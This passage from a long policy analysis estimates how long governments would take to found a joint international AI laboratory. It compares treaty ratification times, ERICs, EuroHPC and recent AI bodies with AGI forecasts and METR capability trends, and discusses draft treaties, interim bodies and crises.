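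A treaty takes longer to enter into force if every signatory must ratify it first. Suppose ten states all want to join, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of ratifying in any month. On average, the sixth ratifies after about 17 months and the tenth after almost five years. The European Space Agency, which needed all ten signatories to ratify, took five years and five months. The same calculation for ITER, which needed all seven, gives more than four years, but ITER took eleven months. Its parties had done much of the domestic work in advance and did not act independently of one another.

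Bellelli and colleagues cite a study of 55 environmental agreements in which those with participation thresholds attracted more ratifications, perhaps because the thresholds made the commitments more credible. A demanding threshold does not always delay a treaty. The Paris Agreement required ratification by 55 countries that together produced 55 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, and it took effect eleven months after its adoption, although its members could set their own targets.

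Free riding is less of a problem for laboratories than for clean-air treaties. Countries that don't join can read the published results, but members get votes, contracts and a say in who uses the machine. CERN and the ESS also charged late members extra. A laboratory's threshold clause, which sets the ratifications needed for its convention to take effect, therefore serves mainly to secure the budget. This is why entry into force at CERN, ESO and EMBL depended on the ratifying states' share of contributions as well as their number.

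### Why laboratories differ from the treaties in these studies

Trade, investment and climate treaties mostly set rules for what governments may do. They don't require anyone to choose a site, estimate the price of a machine or decide whose companies will build it. Haftel and Thompson chose to study investment treaties partly because the texts are so similar, which makes the countries easier to compare. Because of that similarity, the negotiators of a new investment treaty also have much less to invent than ITER's did.

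Adding countries may even slow trade talks but speed up the founding of a laboratory. Each additional country in trade talks has more industries to protect, whereas each additional country in a laboratory contributes money, so the others pay less. When Britain withdrew from ESO, there was one government fewer to satisfy, but the other five had to pay more.

Rule-making treaties can also start small. Countries can cut a few tariffs now and more later, and an emissions agreement does some good even if only half the expected members join. But a half-built reactor is useless, so governments founding a laboratory need to know before they start that enough others will pay. This makes them more cautious about signing.

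A government can also benefit from signing a treaty it never ratifies. Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s and ratified none. Haftel and Thompson report that an important motive was to shift the debate at home in favour of foreign investment, which a signature alone could do. A government that signs a laboratory's convention and never ratifies it may get good publicity, but its partners will soon notice the missing contribution.

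The studies' greatest limitation is that they cover only formal talks, preparation for signature and ratification, which together took six of ITER's twenty-two years and just over five of the SKAO's thirty. Researchers can date the opening of trade talks from news reports, but nobody keeps a list of laboratory proposals that never reached formal talks.

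## Faster legal forms and the record of recent AI bodies

EU law now offers ready-made legal forms that need no treaty, and governments have recently set up several AI bodies within months. A joint AI laboratory could still take longer to found. The ready-made forms shorten the legal steps, but governments must still negotiate funding and sites. The AI bodies that were set up fastest mostly hold meetings and write reports.

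### How long an ERIC takes

The Commission designed the ERIC to save time. The people planning 35 European facilities had urged the Commission to spare them long legal negotiations, according to the European Commission's *Accompanying document to the Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2008). EU ministers adopted the regulation in June 2009, eleven months after the Commission proposed it. With the ERIC, founders no longer needed a treaty or had to work out a legal form for each project, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2014).

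The ERIC legal form spread more slowly than the European Commission expected. Seven ERICs existed in May 2014, and the Commission forecast about 15 by the end of 2015. Going by the publication dates in its *Second Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2018), only 12 existed by then, and the 15th followed in June 2017. By spring 2025 there were 31, according to the slides *Current ERIC applications*.

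Tax rules caused some of the delay. A host country must recognize an ERIC as an international body before the organization can claim exemption from value added tax, and most member states took several years to set up procedures for this. The Netherlands had them in place by 2010 and initially hosted three of the first seven ERICs.

Several ministries, including those for finance and foreign affairs, must also approve an application. Only states and intergovernmental organizations may apply, but scientists usually prepare the project, so ministries often get involved late and raise questions that the scientists have not settled, such as how votes should relate to contributions. The applicants must secure a site and financial commitments before they apply, and their governments budget on different timetables. The European Commission also notes that the regulation sets no time limits for applications.

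In *The European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) as the New Normal?*, Rüffin, Cramer and Tiemann used 75 public documents to trace 42 research facilities. They grouped most of the facilities by the year they joined the ESFRI roadmap, a list of planned facilities that matter to European science.

| Joined the roadmap | Facilities studied | Progress by April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 14 were ERICs by 2017, and the last became one in 2021 |
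| 2008 | 5 | All became ERICs between 2017 and 2019 |
| 2016 | 6 | One was an ERIC |
| 2018 | 5 | Four were candidates |

The 2008 group took nine to eleven years from the roadmap to legal existence, about as long as ESO and EMBL took from first proposal. Rüffin and colleagues estimate that choosing the form and completing the two-step application take at least two to three years. They found that scientists generally liked the ERIC form but struggled to win government support. The team behind KM3NeT, a neutrino telescope, reported that its main challenge was convincing funding authorities that an ERIC was "timely".

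They conclude that governments still bargain over sites, funding and governance much as they did before the ERIC existed. Their sample can't show whether a treaty would have been slower, because they left out facilities that already had another fixed legal form. It does show that the twelve days between the Commission's decision on the European Spallation Source and its legal existence don't indicate how long the whole process takes.

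Most ERICs also have less to build than the Spallation Source. They link facilities that universities and national institutes already run, and according to the European Commission's *Third Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2023), members of most such networks commit money only for central coordination. The slowest of the 2006 group was the Extreme Light Infrastructure, which had large new laser facilities to build. This one case is weak evidence that construction causes delay, and even a network with modest shared costs could wait a decade for its legal status.

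### Joint undertakings and EuroHPC

A joint undertaking is a body that the EU sets up to run a research programme with partners, often companies. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the legal basis for both joint undertakings and the ERIC regulation. The Commission can found an ERIC itself, but only the Council, which is made up of national ministers, can set up a joint undertaking.

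The usual example of speed is EuroHPC, which buys and operates supercomputers with European governments.

| Milestone | Date | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by seven governments | 23 March 2017 | |
| Commission's proposal | 11 January 2018 | Almost 10 months |
| Council regulation | 28 September 2018 | 1 year 6 months |
| Start of work | November 2018 | 1 year 8 months |
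| Independence from the Commission | 23 September 2020 | 3 years 6 months |

*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that EuroHPC was operating ten months after its proposal. That is right if counted from the Commission's formal proposal to the start of work, but the time doubles if counted from the governments' declaration. The Commission then ran EuroHPC for almost two more years, until the new body could manage its own budget.

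Even on the longer count, EuroHPC's governments took only eighteen months to go from a declaration to a founding regulation, while the Spallation Source's partners took four years and seven months to go from their memorandum to legal existence. The most likely reason is that governments have less of the cost to divide when one budget covers much of it. In its 2008 assessment, the European Commission looked at five earlier joint undertakings, including one for the Galileo satellite navigation system, and found that the EU had become a member and the main funder of each.

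At the time, however, the Commission thought joint undertakings would suit new research facilities only in exceptional circumstances, because EU funds for such facilities were limited and member states wanted to keep control of them. It instead proposed the ERIC, which its members fund.

### What each form gives up

Each way of saving time costs the founders something that a treaty could have given them.

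| Legal form | Time to found | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization | 11 to 22 months from signature, usually after years of talks | Speed, and easy amendment later |
| ERIC | At least 2 to 3 years from choosing the form | Private members, and equal terms for countries outside the EU |
| Joint undertaking | 18 months from declaration to regulation (EuroHPC) | Independence from the EU, and permanence |
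| National company | No treaty needed | International status and immunities |
| Consortium agreement | No new legal body needed | Secure long-term funding |

**Members outside the EU.** An ERIC can admit countries outside the EU, but they must first declare that they recognize its legal personality and privileges. By 2018 only Israel and Serbia had done so, although Norway had gained easier access through the European Economic Area. EU members and countries associated with the EU's research programme must together hold a majority of the votes. After Britain announced that it would leave the EU, the Commission began adding a warning to its decisions on ERICs with British members or hosts, because the decisions would stop applying to Britain when it left.

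No similar shortcut exists for a worldwide organization. The European Commission says that it suggested the ERIC as a model to the OECD's Global Science Forum, a group of government science officials, but that the forum declined to pursue it because it seemed too complicated. Founders who want the United States, China or Japan as full and equal members would still have to choose between a treaty, a looser agreement and a company under one country's law.

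**Immunities and staff.** Treaty organizations can usually offer their employees tax-free salaries, immunities and, in some cases, permanent contracts. In 2008 the European Commission thought that such privileges could not be justified for most new facilities. An ERIC keeps some of the tax advantages on its purchases, but employs people under the laws of the countries where it works. The Commission later found that this made it harder to recruit across Europe and move staff between sites.

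A national company avoids these negotiations, but the OECD reports that some governments find it hard to pay membership fees to a company registered in another country. The founders of two X-ray facilities, the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble and the European XFEL near Hamburg, avoided this problem by signing an international convention alongside the company's documents. The convention gives governments a firmer commitment, but they have to negotiate it.

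**Permanence.** The Council set up EuroHPC to run only until the end of 2026, and a second regulation extended it to 2033. CERN's convention has no end date. In a Commission consultation that began in 2007, treaty laboratories said that long-term stability far outweighed the extra effort of negotiating an agreement. They had an interest in saying so, but facility managers who answered the OECD's survey also wanted strong agreements, particularly after the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The OECD adds that strong agreements can be hard to adjust, and that ITER's agreement caused some of the project's delays and rising costs.

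**Control of sensitive technology.** An ERIC must give European researchers effective access to its facilities, may do only limited commercial work and cannot have companies as members. These rules suit a telescope or a survey archive, but would be awkward for a laboratory that had to sell companies access to an AI model while keeping most researchers from getting its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it). A treaty can contain any security rules its members accept, but the members must first agree on them.

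### The proposal for a "CERN for AI"

CFG's blueprint, published in early 2025, proposes a public institution that would train advanced models, develop applications and hardware, and study how to make general-purpose AI reliable. The institution would combine its own teams with research programmes at universities and companies. Its first three years would cost €30 to €35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. The money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners.

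CFG commissioned a legal comparison from The Good Lobby, a non-profit organization. The lawyers compared the original CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, ERICs and Imec, a non-profit research centre. They judged a joint undertaking the best fit, for several reasons:

- It can take money from governments and companies, develop commercial products and share profits among its members.
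- Its board can consist entirely of government representatives, so companies can contribute without controlling it.
- It can admit countries outside the EU. CFG wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders.
- It can set its own terms of employment, which matters because AI companies pay so well.
- The EU can set it up quickly. CFG rejects a treaty organization like CERN because founding one could cause "untenable delays".

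To protect sensitive work, CFG would have two levels of membership. Full members could vote and use the most closely guarded models, while partial members could use only cloud services and less sensitive research. Companies with worrying links to untrusted governments could lose access even if they came from a full member. National representatives would decide strategy but leave daily operations to management.

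CFG's legal case is weakest on employment. CFG argues that earlier joint undertakings adopted restrictive hiring rules voluntarily. But in 2008 the Commission described joint undertakings as EU bodies, subject to the EU's staff and financial regulations, and in 2023 it still counted their employees among personnel working for the EU. A "CERN for AI" would therefore need the Council to write an exception into its founding regulation, which could take time to negotiate. Hiring has been slow at EuroHPC, an existing joint undertaking. CFG cites the European Court of Auditors, which found that EuroHPC had missed its recruitment target in 2023 and had only 36 staff five years after it began work.

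The budget is a larger obstacle to a quick start. The European Commission put the total investment in the 26 ERICs that existed in 2023 at about €9 billion. CFG's proposed institution would need more than three times as much in three years. A joint undertaking makes it easier to combine money from several sources, but the EU and the governments would still have to find the money and agree on where to put the data centres. CFG suggests that the host countries could pay extra, as hosts did at ITER and the Spallation Source.

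CFG also follows the original CERN in proposing that members commit for at least seven years. It considers this necessary because AI chips last only about four years on average, so the institution would soon need to replace its most expensive equipment.

### Why existing EU programmes fall short

The EU already pays for AI computing through its AI Factories, which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. CFG objects that the programme spreads its resources too thinly and has no focused research strategy. Each factory could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, while private companies were building clusters with more than 100,000 of them. CFG also thinks the factories' governance is not suited to the risks of increasingly capable AI.

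In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot for a virtual institute that connects scientists with AI computing, data and funding. It started with €107 million, about 0.3% of what CFG had asked for. RAISE could start quickly because it uses the EU's existing research programme and needs no new laboratory, so its launch is weak evidence of how fast the EU could found the institution that CFG describes.

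Calls for an AI project like CERN began long before CFG's blueprint. In July 2017 the American scientist Gary Marcus proposed an international one in The New York Times. European researchers took up the idea in 2018 and founded CLAIRE, a network that sought a central laboratory and closer links between existing ones. In July 2024 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to pool Europe's resources for AI research, as CERN does for physics.

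The European campaign has therefore lasted about eight and a half years, or more than nine if the count starts with Marcus. Like the International Linear Collider, it is a censored case, and an average of only the AI bodies that governments have set up would omit it. CERN, ESO and EMBL all waited less than a year for their first formal meeting or association, so the early formation of a network like CLAIRE is weak evidence of when a laboratory might follow.

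### Dating the new AI bodies

The other AI bodies needed far less money, and most of them needed no treaty.

| | First commitment by governments | Founding act | Start of work or legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | September 2019 | Opened for signature on 5 September 2024 | January 2026 at the earliest |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 22 September 2024 | Resolution of 26 August 2025 | February 2026 (members appointed) |
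| Network of AI safety institutes | 21 May 2024 | Joint statement of intent | 20 November 2024 (first meeting) |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2019 its members asked a committee to examine whether a treaty on AI was feasible. A second committee began work on the text in April 2022 and finished the draft in March 2024. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The first-day signatories included the United States, Britain and the EU.

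The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not create a laboratory. It takes effect three to four months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, it still lacked the five ratifications, so it could not take effect before January 2026, almost sixteen months after the first signatures and more than six years after the original mandate.

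CERN took four years and nine months to go from first proposal to legal existence, slightly less than the Council of Europe took to go from its mandate to an AI convention that governments could sign. CERN had a slight advantage because it had fewer governments to satisfy, but those governments also had to agree on a site and a budget, which the convention did not require.

The UN's scientific panel on AI took less time to set up because the General Assembly could create it by resolution. Governments promised an independent panel in the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement of 22 September 2024, and the Assembly created it eleven months later. The resolution provided for 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize research on the risks and benefits of AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, almost seventeen months after the promise.

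The idea of an international AI panel had circulated for almost six years before all UN members endorsed it. France and Canada announced plans for one in December 2018, with the UN's climate panel as their model. Those plans became the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. The partnership is a different organization from the UN panel, so those earlier years don't count toward the UN panel's founding time.

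The network of AI safety institutes formed even faster. Governments announced their intention to create it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and it held its first meeting in San Francisco six months later. Its members are national institutes and similar government offices that test advanced AI and study its risks, each funded by its own government. Britain had announced its institute only in November 2023, and CFG praises it for overcoming bureaucratic obstacles and hiring well. A national institute can do this without needing other governments to agree on salaries or a site.

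### Bodies that meet and bodies that build

Scientists and governments founded international science bodies quickly long before AI became a priority. Europe's biologists set up EMBO ten months after their meeting in Ravello, and CERN's interim agreement entered into force eleven weeks after the first signatures. The UN panel's eleven months and the safety institutes' six are ordinary by that standard. EMBO is only a loose comparison for the UN panel because it was a private association, but like the panel, it needed no construction budget.

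The Council of Europe's second committee spent almost two years on the text of its AI treaty, longer than some older treaties took. CERN's governments negotiated their convention in fourteen months, and the UN's members negotiated the 1992 climate convention in fifteen. Three treaties are too few to show that AI makes agreement harder, but they give no support to the idea that governments now negotiate faster because the technology is moving quickly.

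None of the new AI bodies in the table has had to build a large shared facility, so their founding times cannot show how long a joint AI laboratory would take. EuroHPC is a better guide because it had to acquire expensive computers and divide them among countries. Its first supercomputer went into service in Slovenia in April 2021, just over four years after the seven governments' declaration. All six laboratories took far longer to get from first proposal to first operation.

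EuroHPC was faster partly because it could order supercomputers from manufacturers and install them in national computing centres, whereas CERN and ITER had to design machines that nobody had built before. An AI project could also buy most of its hardware, which should save it some of the years that physicists spent on design. But EuroHPC's partners did not have to create a central laboratory or decide who could use a powerful AI model, which are two of the main tasks that the founders of a "CERN for AI" would face.

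## What the lead times imply if transformative AI is near

A joint AI project first proposed in December 2026 would become a legal entity around September 2031 if it took as long as CERN, and in late 2048 if it took as long as ITER. Several forecasters expect AI to match most people at cognitive work well before 2031. Whether 2031 would be too late depends on the forecast and on what governments want the organization to do.

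### What forecasters mean, and when they expect it

Forecasters seldom give a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that matters about as much as the industrial revolution did. They usually predict when AI will reach some level of ability, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define that term differently. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test.

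Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, in his terms, covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026, he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

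Demis Hassabis, another of the company's founders, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, down from three to five earlier that year, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

The shortest forecast for a demanding milestone is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led proposal for middle-sized powers to build advanced AI together, reports that many experts expect superhuman general AI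 within five to ten years.

| Source of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
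| Experts cited by Abecassis and colleagues | Superhuman general AI | Late 2030 to late 2035 |

AI that could automate all white-collar work would surely count as transformative once businesses used it. Minimal AGI is a lower threshold, and it could arrive years before a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The forecasts can move by more than a year in a few months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, a shift about as long as a typical ratification. Automated coding here means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up.

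Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts again in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the shortest forecast.

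Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sceptical case with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Naam finds that extrapolations from METR's tests overestimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Critics have answered that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Naam's comparison is a reason to expect transformative AI later, but it does not provide a date.

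The recent record favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. Todd suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The same rule turns Hassabis's forecast into a range of two to nine years, although a rule drawn from short predictions may not work for long ones.

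### When a new organization would exist

The next table applies the lead times of the earlier organizations to a project that starts in December 2026.

| Position in December 2026 | Precedent | Legal existence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments begin talks on an interim agreement | CERN's provisional Council | May 2027 |
| Governments sign a finished text | The five founding treaties | November 2027 to October 2028 |
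| Someone makes the first proposal | CERN | September 2031 |
| Someone makes the first proposal | ESO | Mid-2037 |
| Someone makes the first proposal | ITER | Late 2048 |

At CERN's pace, the first machine would start operating around 2034. An AI project could shorten that stage by buying its computers, as EuroHPC did.

Counting from December 2026 is generous, because calls for a "CERN for AI" go back to July 2017. If the first call had led to an organization as quickly as the Lausanne proposal led to CERN, the organization would have existed by the spring of 2022. At ESO's pace, it would exist in early 2028. No government has yet signed a founding agreement for such a laboratory, so the idea is already well behind CERN's pace.

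### The chance that the organization comes first

Legg forecasts a 65 percent chance that minimal AGI will arrive before 2028. On that forecast alone, an organization that does not exist by then has at most a 35 percent chance of preceding minimal AGI.

A figure for a particular date requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest is that minimal AGI has the same chance of arriving in every month from now on, provided that it has not arrived already. About 13 months remain before 2028, so the chance that an organization founded t months from now comes first is

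P = 0.35^(t/13)

This gives 30 percent for a treaty that takes fifteen months to enter into force and 1 percent for a project at CERN's pace, which takes 57 months. The second figure is less reliable because it depends on what would happen after 2027. If minimal AGI failed to arrive on schedule, Legg might conclude that it was much harder than he had thought, and the true figure could then be much closer to 35 percent.

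For full AGI, the calculation adds three to six years, treating every length in that range as equally likely. It assumes that Legg's estimate of the gap has not changed since he made it. For the experts cited by Abecassis and colleagues, it spreads the probability evenly from November 2030 to November 2035.

| Organization exists | Before minimal AGI (Legg) | Before full AGI (Legg) | Before superhuman AI (cited experts) |
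|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| March 2028 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| September 2031 | 1% | 70% | 83% |
| Mid-2037 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% |

The entries of 0 and 100 percent follow from the assumed ranges, and nobody should be that certain. Still, the odds depend heavily on the milestone. On the same forecaster's estimates, an organization founded at CERN's pace would almost certainly not exist before minimal AGI, but would have better than even odds of existing before full AGI.

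It also assumes the pace of CERN, the fastest of the six organizations. If a new project were equally likely to take as long as any of the six, its chance of preceding superhuman AI on the cited experts' dates would fall from 83 to 14 percent, because the other five took more than ten years.

### Fifteen months of AI progress

Even if an organization began operating in time, AI would have changed while parliaments were considering its treaty. One way to estimate the change is with the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time.

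METR's latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Fifteen months, the median time from signature to entry into force, would therefore contain just over four doublings:

15 / 3.6 ≈ 4.2, and 2^4.2 ≈ 18

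If the trend holds, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 490 hours, or roughly twelve working weeks. It would double three times during the fastest of the five ratifications and six times during the slowest. Over CERN's whole lead time it would double almost sixteen times, to nearly 800 working years, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far.

The trend looks fairly solid over shorter periods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A 10 percent change in either direction would put the fifteen-month increase between 14-fold and 25-fold. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

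Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

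Even the lower estimate is a problem for treaty drafters, because any clause that named a particular model, chip or level of performance could be out of date before it took effect. CERN's drafters avoided a milder form of this problem by specifying only a minimum energy for the larger accelerator.

### Limits before laboratories

Some people conclude that governments should put off founding a laboratory and agree on limits instead. If dangerous AI is a year or two away, they argue, the world lacks enforcement, which another research centre would not provide. A new public laboratory would start well behind the leading companies. Merging those companies into one project might stop them racing, but they would resist it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

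*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows what an agreement of this kind might contain. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Within 120 days of entry into force, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. To keep clauses from becoming outdated, the draft would let the head of a new agency change the thresholds immediately in an emergency for thirty days, after which a council would have to approve the change.

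But limits have lead times too, and some in the draft's own notes are discouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments had founded more than a decade earlier. AI has no such agency, so the draft has to create one. Setting limits first would therefore still require founding an international organization, although one that inspects needs less construction before it can start than one that trains models.

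A worldwide ban also needs the countries most reluctant to accept it, while a laboratory can begin with whichever governments are willing to pay. The argument for putting limits first is stronger when the limits come from national law or an agreement among companies, because neither needs ratification. A pause imposed in either way could give a treaty organization the time it needs, as long as companies and countries outside the pause did not use those months to catch up.

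### Drafts for a sudden opening

Another response is to write the treaty before anyone is ready to sign it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that some event could suddenly change political opinion, and that leaders might then move quickly with whatever plan was available. Forethought, a research organization, therefore offers a draft treaty in plain English. Its main terms are specific enough to argue about:

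- The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and votes would follow shares. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.
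- Half of the data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

Even at CERN's pace, going from a first proposal to a signed text takes three and a half years in the dates above. Starting with a draft can save only part of that time. ESO and EMBL had CERN's convention to copy and still took more than nine years to reach signature, because their governments had not decided to pay. In Forethought's scenario, the event itself would supply the political will, and drafting could then become the main delay.

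How much time the draft would save also depends on whether it suits the political situation when governments are ready to negotiate. Forethought expects many of its details to be wrong, and a government that disliked its share of the votes would reopen the question. Still, a few lawyers and researchers can write a draft for very little money. A worked proposal would help an official who has to settle votes, cost shares and control of the model weights in a few weeks, and several proposals that assume different members would help more.

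### Starting with an interim body

The best precedent for a quick start is CERN's provisional Council, which governments negotiated and brought into force in about four and a half months. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a commercial example, Intelsat. Governments opened talks on a shared satellite network in 1962, signed interim agreements in 1964 and had a satellite in orbit in 1965.

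An interim AI body could hire staff, write security rules and compare sites while governments negotiated the permanent treaty. It would also let governments try a faster way of working. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, ITER and Intelsat as precedents, but concede in a note that these would need significant adaptation to be agile and fast enough. They suggest giving appointed leaders the freedom to run the project under member states' oversight, and avoiding the long searches for consensus that have slowed some earlier projects.

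The CERN comparison makes this plan look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, the governments that acted quickly in early 1952 were responding to a proposal that was more than two years old and that experts had already worked on for months. On the same timeline, a first proposal in December 2026 would lead to an interim agreement taking effect only in the spring of 2029. Second, CERN's governments risked less than 3 percent of their construction budget before the convention took effect. The same share of the budget that CFG proposed for its "CERN for AI" would be €850 million to €1 billion, which finance ministries would hardly treat as a trial.

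Interim terms might also be harder to agree on for AI. Fearon's theory suggests that governments bargain less over an arrangement they expect to replace soon. Forethought's draft is an interim arrangement, but its members would have until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, to make a permanent one. If AGI arrived during the interim period, the temporary voting rules would govern the decisions members cared about most. Governments that understood this would bargain as hard over those rules as over permanent ones.

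That objection has less force for a body with modest powers. Governments could quickly reach an interim agreement to share tests, plan secure data centres and draft a permanent agreement, while leaving out control of a powerful model. They would have an organization sooner, but it would not yet be the one most advocates want.

### What a crisis would change

People who hope for a fast treaty often count on a crisis to prompt it, such as a serious accident or clear evidence that one country is close to AGI. Forethought argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed they might lose all influence. Countries that supply chip-making equipment could threaten to withhold it unless the United States shared control. If the United States agreed, it could gain their talent, their money and a secure supply of chips.

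Fearon's model shows why this might or might not work. In the earlier example of two states competing to host a laboratory, the average wait was 20 months. If a crisis doubles the cost of waiting from €90 million to €180 million a year, the average wait falls to 10 months. But if the crisis also doubles the value both states place on controlling the laboratory, from €300 million to €600 million, the average wait returns to 20 months.

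The kind of crisis therefore matters. An accident that frightened every government equally would mainly make it worse to have no agreement. A breakthrough in one country would also make control more valuable, and that country might prefer to continue alone.

The histories suggest that a crisis can either speed up or delay the founding of an organization. The first Soviet atomic test helped remove obstacles to founding CERN, while the war in Algeria delayed ESO because French ministers had no time for a telescope. In an AI crisis, ministers would not neglect AI in the same way, but they might spend the first months on emergency measures at home.

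Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. But it thinks they are more likely to believe that AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. Sharing costs would then be a larger part of the case for joining, and the bargaining would look more like ITER's.

### Whether a late organization is worth having

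Abecassis and colleagues say their proposed partnership is "not all-or-nothing". Even if it never caught up with the leading companies, its members would gain trained researchers, good datasets and computing centres that their own industries could use. If AI progress stalled, the members would have lost little. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that the time to act is running out and that latecomers risk lasting weakness.

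They estimate that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, growing 1.9-fold a year. At that rate it would cost about $140 billion in 2031, when a project at CERN's pace would first exist in law, so waiting could be expensive. They warn that such estimates have serious limitations, and growth this fast may well slow. But CERN's governments had no comparable reason to hurry, because accelerator prices were not rising nearly as fast.

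The proposal also aims to end members' dependence on American or Chinese systems, which is a stricter goal than building national expertise. Abecassis and colleagues write that only models competitive with the best would achieve this. By that standard, a project that arrived late and stayed behind would have failed, whatever else it produced.

Forethought's plan is even more sensitive to timing. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A founding treaty that took effect after a company or a single government had built AGI could not provide that monopoly from the start.

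Other tasks have later deadlines. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a "CERN for AI" that would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, then develop AI well beyond human ability, and finally distribute versions of it around the world. An organization founded too late for the first steps could still help distribute the benefits, test models or check that countries kept their promises. Those jobs would need a different founding agreement from the one most laboratory proposals describe, so it would help if governments decided early which of these jobs they would still want done in 2031.

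### Are six laboratories a fair comparison?

All these dates are based on the assumption that an AI project would resemble CERN, ITER and the others. It would differ in at least three ways that affect how governments bargain: companies already lead the field, much of the work is secret, and the two strongest countries are rivals.

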